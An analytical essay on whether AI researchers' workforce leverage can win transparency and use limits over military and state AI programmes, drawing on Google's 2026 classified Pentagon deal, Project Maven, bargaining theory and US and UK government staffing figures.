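# Workforce dependence as a lever for transparency over state and military AI programmes

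## Who builds AI for governments, and what researchers can ask for

Workforce dependence is a government's need for skilled people whom it cannot quickly train, hire or replace. The need is acute in artificial intelligence because armies, intelligence agencies and police forces want the strongest systems, and most of the people able to build them work for companies and universities. Those people may have leverage, meaning the ability to change another party's decision by making it worse off if it refuses. Since 2018, groups of them have tried to use it on state and military AI programmes, meaning AI work that a government does, buys or funds in defence, intelligence or policing. They have asked for information about what the programmes do, limits on them, and promises of good conduct. The question here is how often such requests succeed, and for how long.

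On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google was negotiating with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) to put Gemini, its main AI model, on classified military networks, and the signers asked Pichai to refuse all such work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main fears were lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They wrote that on secret work "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", in a passage reproduced in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with it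 cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and the Pentagon may now use Gemini on those networks for any lawful government purpose.

Google staff disagree about how much leverage they had. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed current and former employees who thought most of it had gone since 2018, when a staff protest led the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. They blamed layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' hope that AI would replace engineers. Seven months later Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, heard nearly the opposite from staff at the London office of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, who said researchers there are so hard to replace that the laboratory has laid nobody off in years. Neither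 group is neutral, since Nolan's sources were speaking a week after a defeat, and Steinhorn's were organising a union and needed colleagues to believe in their own strength. Both may also be right, since Google's researchers could be very hard to replace even if the Pentagon can replace Google fairly easily.

### Three ways a state gets AI

A state can employ the builders itself. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, has conscripts write its software, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory employs civilian scientists. Working directly for the state makes these people easy to inform and hard to organise. A soldier who refuses a lawful order commits an offence, and the agency that employs a scientist also decides which secrets that scientist sees.

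A government can also pay universities and laboratories. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs no laboratories and funds universities and firms to do its research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology operates Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department. A professor can usually decline a defence grant and keep the job, though the agency can then offer the money to another group.

The last route is to buy from companies, which is how governments now get the most capable systems. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Gemini, and by March 2026 Google had made AI agents available to the Pentagon's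 three million staff for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. On 1 May 2026, four days after the Google letter, the Pentagon named eight companies whose AI it would run on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

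Military work can be harder to refuse under these contracts than under older defence contracts, because it is harder to separate from other work. An aircraft maker builds a fighter to order, and the engineers on the project know what it is for, whereas Gemini is one product with many customers. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October 2026 because she could no longer stand to work for a company that sold AI to the American and Israeli militaries. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan of a similar worry, that improvements made in good faith might now serve other ends "with not enough oversight to harm people". DeepMind's London staff have demanded an individual right to decline projects on moral grounds. That right would keep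 an aircraft engineer off the fighter, but it protects DeepMind staff less, because someone who improves the general model has often already contributed to the military version.

"Researchers" here means researchers and engineers in corporate and academic laboratories, roughly the group that Reis (2025) calls AI workers in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*. The term excludes the data labellers and content moderators whose labour the systems also need, and whom employers replace more easily. Reis argues from international political economy, the study of how states and large firms share power, that governments have good reason to rely on strong technology companies and little reason to restrain them. If so, pressure from inside the companies might have to make up for some of the missing regulation. The position paper offers an argument and a few examples rather than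 data, and Reis concedes that resistance to military work seems to have weakened in recent years.

### Two links between the researcher and the state

Most AI researchers can therefore influence the state only through an employer. They must first get the employer to refuse a contract, ask for limits in it, or publish something about it, and the employer must then get the state to accept. Employees can threaten to leave, sign petitions or join a union, and their leverage depends on how much losing them would hurt the company. The company can withhold its product, and its leverage depends on whether the state has another supplier.

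Pressure from individuals and petitioners failed to move Google's management in April 2026. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had written a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts in his own time. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that nobody at the company evaluated it before Google signed.

Google's employees got the company to let its Project Maven contract expire in March 2019, but the Pentagon then gave the work to Palantir, a data-analysis company that had no such objections to defence work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested almost in isolation whether a company's refusal can change what the government does, because Anthropic's own leadership insisted on the limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon dropped the company and designated it a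 supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier's products from defence work, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours.

One-in-three odds at each of the two links would give researchers a one-in-nine chance overall if the links were independent, but they are dependent in a way that mostly hurts the researchers. Managers who have seen the state punish a rival for refusing will weigh that risk when their own staff ask them to refuse. Nolan makes this point about Google, which could answer its critics by citing both the legal and business danger of holding out and the competitors who had already agreed. A weak second link therefore weakens the first. The effect could run the other way if staff at several companies refused together, because the state would then have fewer places to go. The Next Web reported that about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter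 in February 2026 supporting Anthropic's position. The letter was a small step toward joint refusal. It is odd for a company's staff to ask for solidarity with a competitor, and it makes sense only if they expect to lose at the second link.

### Disclosure, use restrictions and ethics commitments

Researchers' requests mostly fall into three categories, which differ in who can grant them and how easily the grantor can withdraw what it granted.

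Disclosure means giving people information about a programme that they would otherwise lack. The DeepMind researcher whom Nolan interviewed hoped that staff could use their remaining leverage to make leaders "at least commit to more transparency". Many colleagues did not know that Google had negotiated a classified contract, let alone signed one, because the company had never clearly told them.

A use restriction is a binding limit on what a system may do or what its owner may do with it. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract in response to heavy criticism, including from OpenAI employees. The new wording, which is about as specific as such clauses get, rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals" with the company's models, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’*. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,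 told employees that the Pentagon's position was that the company does not get to make operational decisions. This leaves open who would notice a breach and what they could do about it.

Ethics commitments are principles, pledges or review processes that outsiders cannot enforce. Google's employees asked for one in their 2018 letter against Project Maven, which called on the company to "draft, publicise and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology (quoted in Euronews, *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use*, 2026). Google responded with a set of AI principles that included a narrower pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the pledge from its website in February 2025, without needing anyone's consent. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's London staff have since asked for the pledge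 to be restored and for an independent ethics oversight body.

A commitment is the easiest of the three to win, because the employer can make it alone and gives up little immediately by doing so, but the employer can withdraw it just as easily. Use restrictions need the state's agreement. They also depend on disclosure, because nobody can enforce a limit on uses that nobody outside the programme can see. Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human control, but the signers of the April letter judged such language unenforceable on secret networks, so they asked for no classified work at all.

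Disclosure also varies with its audience, and researchers might have four in mind. Staff want to know what they are helping to build, if only to decide whether to stay. An auditor, such as the oversight body that the London staff want, could compare a contract's terms with what the customer did, if the customer allowed it. A legislature can go further by changing the law or cutting the budget, and the intelligence committees of the US Congress already hear secret briefings on programmes unknown to the public. The public can judge only what reaches it, and much of what it has learned about military AI contracts came from outsiders. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) recounts how The Intercept, a news site, sued to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, without any researcher having to bargain for them.

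Researchers have occasionally won greater transparency for the public. DeepMind's employment contracts barred staff from ever disparaging the company. Liguori broke that term when she resigned and went to the press, and Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Former employees will be freer to criticise Google, but the Pentagon has conceded nothing.

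### What secrecy does to a demand

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how serious the damage would be. To see classified material, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation and can refuse or withdraw. The person must also have a "need to know", so even someone with the highest clearance may see only the material that a particular task requires. Passing classified material to someone not authorised to see it can be a crime.

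An employer can grant higher pay without asking anyone, and workers can check on payday whether it kept its word and compare notes. None of this holds for disclosure about a classified programme. The secrets belong to the state, so Google could not reveal how the military uses Gemini even if its managers wanted to. Often the company does not know either. Secret networks are commonly "air-gapped", or physically cut off from the internet, and on such a network, The Next Web explains, Google cannot see users' questions, the model's answers, or the decisions that follow. If Google sent cleared engineers to check, they could not report a breach to the uncleared colleagues whose protest had won the restriction. The state also controls clearances, so it can keep out the people most inclined to ask.

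According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management maintains that a union could legally bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies its members work on.

A government can often release the existence of a contract, its price, its terms and the procedure for reviewing uses without revealing any operations. The records that The Intercept obtained are of this kind. Researchers are therefore much more likely to win a demand for a contract's wording than a demand to know what the system did last week. The wording is less useful, though, because it shows the terms the customer agreed to but not whether the customer kept to them.

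### Four questions for every case

It helps to ask the same four questions about each protest of this kind: what did the researchers demand, what did they win, how long did those gains last, and did the work move to other people, firms or institutions? Such protests tend to be remembered as victories or defeats, which hides most of what matters about them.

Project Maven shows why all four questions are necessary. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition demanding that the company leave the project and adopt a policy against building warfare technology, and at least 12 resigned. Google agreed to leave and made a weaker pledge. Its withdrawal from Maven held, but the pledge lasted less than seven years, and the company has since actively sought military business. Judged by the first two questions, the campaign is the best-known success AI researchers have had against a military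 programme. It did less well on the fourth, because Palantir took over the work and the programme continued.

A concession that follows a protest is weak evidence that the protest caused it, because a company may drop a contract for commercial reasons and let its employees take the credit. If the state finds a replacement, that does not prove the refusal was futile, since the state may have lost months or settled for a worse system. The delay and any loss of quality show how far the state depended on the people who refused. In classified programmes, these are also the hardest facts to find out, because the state can keep secret both the delay and who took over the work.

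## Bargaining theory: when scarcity gives researchers power

A researcher who objects to an employer's military contract can leave, or can stay and try to change the decision. The economist Hirschman (1974) calls these responses "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that revisits his 1970 book of the same name. The book dealt mainly with customers of failing firms and members of failing organisations. According to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, Richard Freeman and James Medoff were the first to apply the theory to employees, in 1984.

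Exit and voice support each other up to a point. Managers have more reason to listen to people who could quickly find another job, as AI researchers usually could. But the people who care most also tend to leave first, which leaves nobody to complain. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a short summary of Hirschman's book, retells his example of the Nigerian railways. The customers most likely to complain moved their goods to lorries, and the railways lost the pressure that might have improved them. A laboratory can lose the same pressure if all its objectors resign.

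Exit can also go unnoticed. Hirschman pointed out that if dissatisfied customers keep switching between equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and may never learn that anything is wrong. AI researchers who leave over military work are in a similar position now that the Pentagon has classified agreements with Google, OpenAI and six other companies. If a scientist moves from Google to OpenAI in protest, Google loses an employee but the Pentagon loses nothing, because it has agreements with both companies.

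### Belfield's explanation of the early successes

Bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side through disagreement while limiting one's own. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, apply this to strikes. A union is strong if a strike would lose the employer many sales but lose union members few wages and jobs. An employer is strong if it can sell from stock or bring in replacements until the strikers run out of money. Who can hold out longer depends mostly on the product, how the firm makes it, the state of the economy, the size and organisation of the two sides, and how firmly the workers stick together.

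*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) used this list to explain why AI researchers had won several campaigns between 2013 and 2019. It opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

A company with stock to sell can withstand a strike for longer than one without. Belfield thought technology companies would feel a strike quickly because online services need constant maintenance. He also thought Google was easier to embarrass than Palantir, because Google depends on the public's goodwill while Palantir sells to a few large clients. This reasoning fits a search engine better than a model sold to an army. Like stock, a finished model already installed on a classified network would remain usable if the people who built it walked out. They could withhold only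 repairs and the next version, which would matter more the faster models improve.

Belfield attributed researchers' bargaining power mainly to their skill and scarcity. An employer can keep a warehouse open with managers and temporary staff, but it cannot run a research laboratory that way, and the high salaries of the time showed that companies were competing for too few people. He expected both advantages to shrink somewhat, because universities were training more specialists and companies that moved from inventing methods to applying them would need fewer exceptional people. He left open whether demand would grow faster than the supply of new specialists.

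Employers had the advantage in organisation because few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements stopped many from speaking publicly even after they had left. The union drive at DeepMind is an attempt to change this, and one employee told Fortune that it could be a way of "restoring that leverage". Belfield was more hopeful about workers' commitment, because several people had resigned publicly and the field shared a culture formed at a handful of conferences. He worried that newcomers who had never been part of that small community might be less willing to act together.

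Belfield's other explanation is that researchers can influence policy without withholding labour, as an epistemic community, which is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should follow. Governments listen to them because they need advice, and nuclear scientists and strategists helped to shape the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in this way. Belfield took the conditions for persuasion from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. It helps if the issue is pressing and poorly understood, if policy is still at an early or technical stage, and if the experts can reach decision-makers. They also need respected data, aims that existing institutions can accept, and more unity than their opponents have.

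AI researchers met most of these conditions in the 2010s. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and members of the field helped bring the subject to the United Nations, though no ban followed. Experts can persuade a diplomat or a legislator without a manager's agreement, even if they are easy to replace. Their advice influences only governments that want it, and Belfield expected this influence to shrink as the subject became more familiar and more political.

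Belfield concluded that the campaigns had succeeded because researchers shared a coherent culture and because companies badly wanted the few people available. He warned that neither condition was sure to last, and that the "window of influence may be shrinking". This was a reasonable reading of the 2010s, but the evidence that scarcity was the cause is weak. He considered only a few prominent campaigns, and he judged each factor himself rather than measuring it. One of his own examples also counts against the explanation. In 2018 staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote letters opposing their employers' work with US immigration agencies, with no clear success, although those companies were competing for much the same people as Google.

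Lovely disagrees with Nolan's sources at Google, writing in the 2026 newsletter article *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI workers are close to the height of their power.

An appendix to Belfield's paper treats employees, management and government as three players who must all agree before companies take up weapons work. Later events suggest that this overstated employees' power. Google signed its classified deal over its employees' objections. Employees cannot veto such work and can only make it harder for the company to go ahead.

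### The employer's decision

Suppose a company expects some staff to leave if it signs a military contract. For each person, multiply the chance that the contract makes them leave (p) by what losing them would cost (c), and add up the results. A company that cares only about money will refuse the contract when

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ > V + R

V is the contract's value to the company. R is the damage the company expects the government to do if the company refuses, weighted by its likelihood. All figures in this table are invented.

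| Who might leave | Chance that each leaves | Cost of losing each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 staff | 2% | $3 million | $36 million |
| One leading scientist | 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |

If the contract is worth $200 million and the company expects no retaliation for refusing it, the company can ignore the 600 staff but not the one scientist. Now suppose it expects retaliation to cost $2 billion, perhaps because it sees a one-in-five chance of a $10 billion loss. Refusing then has an expected cost of $2.2 billion, far more than the expected loss from the scientist. Even the certain departure of all 600 staff would cost only $1.8 billion. It would take five such scientists, with a combined expected loss of $2.5 billion, to change the company's mind.

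Turner made a rough version of this calculation in early 2026. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten stars, or even one, might be enough. He settled on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean within a day or two, but Google made the deal anyway. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave. Nobody outside Google can confirm this, so it remains unknown whether a threat from Dean would have worked. Dean did leave in August 2026 to start a company, after Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him, but there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

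The 2 per cent in the table may be too high. When Turner published his account in mid-2026, he knew of one other person who had left over the deal. Two departures at $3 million each come to $6 million.

The formula also overstates the staff's power, because a company can pay people it fears losing to stay. Turner imagined Google offering $15 million retention bonuses to senior people who threatened to leave together. If $15 million would keep the leading scientist, the threat can cost the company no more than that, however much the departure would have cost. The most powerful threat therefore comes from someone who would leave whatever the company offered, provided the company believes the threat.

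V and R are hard to estimate. The profit on a $200 million contract is much less than $200 million, but the contract may lead to other government work. Google already has a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web. Before February 2026, a company might reasonably have put R near zero, but that became much harder to justify once the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge later described the label as illegal retaliation, which should lower R for the next company if other courts agree.

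### The state's decision

If the company does refuse, the state loses only the difference in value between this supplier and the next best one, plus whatever it loses while switching. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best AI system is worth $1 billion a year to an army and the second best is worth $900 million. Switching to the second best costs the army $100 million a year. If the army needs six months to install the replacement and has nothing in the meantime, it loses $550 million in the first year. Most of that loss comes from the delay, which an army avoids if it already has a second system running.

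The Pentagon has eight AI suppliers, so it loses little if any one of them refuses work. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider.

A state has reason to accept a company's limit when the limit would hurt it less than losing the company. A ban on something the army does not plan to do should be easy to accept, but a government may object to letting any supplier set limits, and then even a small restriction is hard to accept. Researchers would gain far more by getting every capable supplier to refuse at once, because the army in the example would then lose the full $1 billion a year. But each company would know that the first to give in could expect a very high price.

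### Free-riding and urgency

If a company drops a contract, everyone who opposed it benefits, including people who did nothing, while those who resigned or spoke out bear the consequences themselves. Each opponent therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the effort to others. Hirschman thought that people who seem apathetic about a public issue often care strongly but expect someone else to act. In an invented example, an engineer would give $50,000 to see a contract dropped, and resigning would raise the chance of that by one in a thousand. Resigning is then worth $50 to the engineer but costs a salary. Even if a thousand engineers were in this position, and would together give $50 million to stop the contract, none of them would resign.

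Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice, so more people do it, but managers can discount it for the same reason. People are also more likely to act if they know that others will. Reis applies the sociological term "critical mass" to AI workers. It means the minimum number of people or amount of money that collective action needs. Turner posted in an internal DeepMind channel partly to show colleagues that they were not alone, then wrote privately to people who had reacted with a heart. One message drew more than 125 hearts. His plan to rely on Dean was partly a way to avoid free-riding, since a person acting alone has nobody to free-ride on and there is no group whose members a manager can pressure one by one.

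People sometimes stop free-riding. After the US invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970, Hirschman saw protest break out on a scale that he had not allowed for in his book. He concluded that taking part can become a reward in itself. Turner's campaign similarly began with his anger after federal immigration officers killed at least two people in January 2026. But the appetite for protest rises and falls sharply, which is a problem for researchers because a military contract may run for years.

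Urgency can both strengthen and weaken researchers' bargaining position. An army at war loses more from each month without a system, so a refusal hurts it more. But it also has more reason to punish those who refuse, and researchers who believe their country is in danger are less likely to want to refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon used deadlines to its advantage. A memo of 9 January gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, and on 25 February Anthropic had two days left to answer an ultimatum. Such deadlines limit the time staff have to find each other and agree on a demand. Google's policy staff told Turner that he would wait months for a response to his proposed framework, but the company signed within weeks.

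### Why disclosure is hard to enforce

Even if researchers overcome all this and win a promise of disclosure, the company has reason to keep it only if breaking it would be costly, and that depends on somebody noticing. If staff could cost the company $500 million but would catch a broken promise only one time in fifty, a breach would cost the company $10 million on average.

One in fifty may be optimistic for secret work, because each person sees only part of it. An engineer who adapts a model for military servers may not know who uses it, and an officer who uses it may not know what limits the contract sets. Spotting a breach requires putting the two facts together, which the rules on classified work discourage. Even a company's head may be unable to do it. Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of an Iranian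 girls' school.

Researchers have the most leverage before the company signs the contract, while the state is still waiting for the system. But the company has to keep its promise of disclosure for years afterwards, when the military already has the model and some of the researchers who won that promise have left.

Turner's framework tried to deal with these problems. A neutral auditor, agreed by both sides, would check that the military kept human control over targeting. If the government insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memoranda justifying the government's intended uses. A seven-person body of senior staff would also advise on contracts. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have to disclose this, and managers could not abolish the body without giving notice and revealing its unresolved findings. Google could have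 set up the staff body alone, since it concerns the company's own conduct, but it needed the Pentagon's consent for the auditor and the memoranda, the parts that would have shown what the military was doing.

Hassabis has said that an oversight board would probably fail when it mattered most, and that he could achieve more by earning Google's trust and having a seat at the table. Turner replies that an executive at the table faces the same pressure as a board would, owns shares in the company and has no duty to report. The visible evidence slightly favours Turner, because the language on weapons and surveillance in Google's 2026 contract was not binding. Outsiders cannot tell whether Hassabis prevented something worse.

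### Does refusal hand the work to the less scrupulous?

Many researchers who accept military work argue that it would go ahead without them, done by people with fewer scruples. They are often right that it would go ahead. Palantir took over Project Maven when Google left, and this displacement of refused work to other people or firms is now easier because the Pentagon has so many suppliers. Turner himself concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its models.

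One reply is that replacement takes time and may produce a worse system. In the invented example, an army with no second supplier lost $550 million in a year, which might well be enough to make it negotiate. This argument is strong where few people can do the work and no substitute is ready, but weak for a general-purpose model when several companies sell something nearly as capable.

Another reply is that a refusal affects later decisions. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Project Maven after a protest nearly eight years earlier. Several Google researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which revived the worry that the company might back out again. But a government can also protect itself against refusals. Michael described the agreements with eight companies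 as a response to the dispute with Anthropic, and they make the next refusal less disruptive.

Precedent also affects other companies. Turner thinks that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. This is speculative, but it fits the two-link model, in which several companies refusing together could achieve a great deal more than the little that one achieves alone. Under this model, each company that signs also makes refusal look more futile to the rest.

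The second half of the claim, that worse people will take over, is harder to dismiss. If the scrupulous leave, the programme loses the staff most likely to report a fault or an abuse, just as the railways lost their most demanding customers. But staying has its own danger. Hirschman's example is the Johnson administration, where officials gave a doubter the role of devil's advocate, listened to him occasionally and discounted what he said. Someone who stays inside a military AI programme to restrain it could end up in the same role and, if the work is classified, may never learn whether an objection changed anything.

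## Workforce figures: how far governments depend on scarce AI researchers

In December 2025 the US government set out to hire 1,000 early-career engineers, data scientists and other technologists for two-year terms through Tech Force, a scheme run by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). About 500 were at work by November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, had complained in July that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026).

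When a government fills only half its AI posts, whether the shortage helps a researcher who refuses military work depends on which people are missing and why. Most official figures cover ordinary engineers, who connect AI systems to an agency's data, keep them running and evaluate what suppliers offer. Very few cover the small number of researchers who can lead the building of a new general-purpose model. An agency can usually replace an engineer, given time, but a laboratory that loses a research leader may lose a whole line of research.

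### Staffing in the American government

Tech Force found willing people faster than agencies could employ them. By mid-April 2026 OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates, but by late May it had hired only about 200, of whom 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Officials blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, also blamed hiring rules that favour military veterans, and was put on administrative leave for saying so publicly. A shortage of this kind gives objectors little leverage, because hundreds of people are already waiting to do the work.

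The government is also borrowing managers from technology companies. The managers take unpaid leave and keep company shares they have earned but not yet received. Twenty-nine companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, joined Tech Force at its launch, according to ClearanceJobs' *200k salaries and national impact* (2026). Scale AI and eight others followed in June, and OPM expects them to nominate employees for government service and help Tech Force members into private jobs afterwards. Managers who still hold shares in the supplier that nominated them seem unlikely to press for disclosure about its contracts.

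Tech Force's 500 engineers are a large number for a scheme of this kind. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. But the government's own cuts have been much larger. It lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and May 2026, so the 500 engineers amount to about 3 per cent of the loss.

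The cuts went well beyond IT. The staff of 22 major agencies fell by more than 11 per cent over 2025, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Department shed about 10 per cent of its civilian staff, or more than 78,000 people, and did not consistently analyse the effects, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026).

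The US government would be unlikely to have let so many technical staff go if it had thought them irreplaceable. It may have misjudged, since the cuts hurt at least one military AI project. *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (Defense One, 2025) reports that current and former officials said the cuts were crippling progress on Advana, a data platform central to the Pentagon's AI plans. One of them described an 80 per cent cut in contract staff and turnover of nearly 60 per cent.

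In spring 2025 almost everyone at the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team that built quick, Silicon Valley-style technical fixes, decided to resign. According to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*, they attributed the decision to pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. The Pentagon planned to close the team and pass many of its duties to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was itself losing leaders and technical staff. An official told DefenseScoop, a trade news site, that the office was "clearly in crisis". The resignations are an imperfect test of leverage because the team was not bargaining for disclosure or limits on use, but they do show how the Pentagon responded to losing nearly a whole unit at once.

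No one can calculate a vacancy rate for military AI posts, because the Pentagon has not settled which posts those are. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The Pentagon later promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and finish the exercise by March 2027. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO nothing further.

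### Staffing in Britain

The British government wants 10 per cent of civil servants to work in digital, data or cyber roles by 2030. Mian (2026), the top civil servant at the science department, restated the target in a July letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and conceded that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". The share rose from 4.9 to 5.2 per cent between April and October 2025, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). At that pace it would reach 10 per cent in late 2033.

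In 2024 about half the roles advertised in civil service digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled, and 70 per cent of departments reported trouble recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills. These are Public Accounts Committee figures, reported in Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025). The government blamed limits on pay. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the committee thought some of the shortages "self-inflicted" because departments had rationed their digital posts while trying to double the digital workforce.

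These figures cover the whole civil service, and the digital profession includes user researchers and delivery managers as well as data scientists, so they are a poor guide to the number of AI researchers and a worse one to the number in military work. According to a January 2025 UK Parliament report, a witness told the House of Commons Defence Committee that there was little reported data on the size and structure of the country's defence AI sector. The witness also said that the Ministry of Defence had not published its plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The ministry was short of AI specialists at the time, but the shortage had not made it more open.

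### Pay, citizenship and movement between employers

ClearanceJobs puts Tech Force salaries at about $200,000. The British defence ministry offered up to £185,000 for a chief AI officer, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000*. Leading researchers at AI companies can get pay packages worth a billion dollars, according to Lovely. That is about 5,000 times a Tech Force engineer's annual salary.

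Governments are barely competing for star AI researchers. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) set a goal that at least a third of outside hires across the government should be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). The pay gap with industry is much narrower for a young engineer than for a star, and two years in government with a route back to a partner company may be a decent start to a career. Governments get the work of star researchers by buying their employers' products.

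Leading AI researchers are scarce, and they have occasionally won major concessions from their employers. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders turned down a rival offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. According to Lovely, Google agreed in return that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) it built. The board met once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay and that of their staff. The ban on military use lasted about a decade.

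Three people won a use restriction there before the sale, when Google wanted something only they could give. After the sale, the company found it cheaper to pay them than to let them leave. Thousands of employees have since failed to win the restriction back. This is a single case, so it cannot show how often such people get their way.

Citizenship rules further shrink the pool of researchers that governments can hire directly. War Force, a branch of Tech Force that recruits engineers for the Pentagon, accepts only US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. British MPs found that many people who study AI or work on relevant private projects are not British nationals, according to The Stack's *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset*.

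A government can benefit from the work of foreign researchers who cannot get security clearance. A researcher at Google who could never get an American clearance can still improve Gemini, and the Pentagon receives the improvement with the next version. But nobody may lawfully tell that researcher what Gemini does on a secret network. Clearance rules therefore make governments more dependent on companies and prevent many of the companies' researchers from learning how the state uses their work.

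How often researchers change employer matters mainly to the employers, because the Pentagon loses little when a researcher moves from one of its suppliers to another. Staff told Steinhorn that DeepMind's human resources team worries about attrition, partly because the technology changes so fast that new recruits may finish training on a model the laboratory has already replaced.

### From dependence on people to dependence on suppliers

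In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, concluded that the Pentagon's shortage of AI talent was one of the greatest obstacles to getting the country ready for AI by 2025. When 2025 began, the Pentagon had still not counted its AI workforce. It was still able to provide its staff with AI agents by early 2026 because it bought them from Google.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. The figures count models, not people, but they are a fair guide to where the people who can build them work. Britain has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its National Audit Office found in 2025 that departments relied heavily on a small number of technology suppliers and lacked digital buying skills,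 according to Government Transformation's *NAO highlights critical gaps in Government digital procurement* (2025).

If only ten people can build a system, they can leave an army without one by refusing to work, but they cannot take back a finished model that the army has already bought. To use the model, the army needs its own engineers to install it and connect it to military data, and Tech Force and War Force recruit these engineers.

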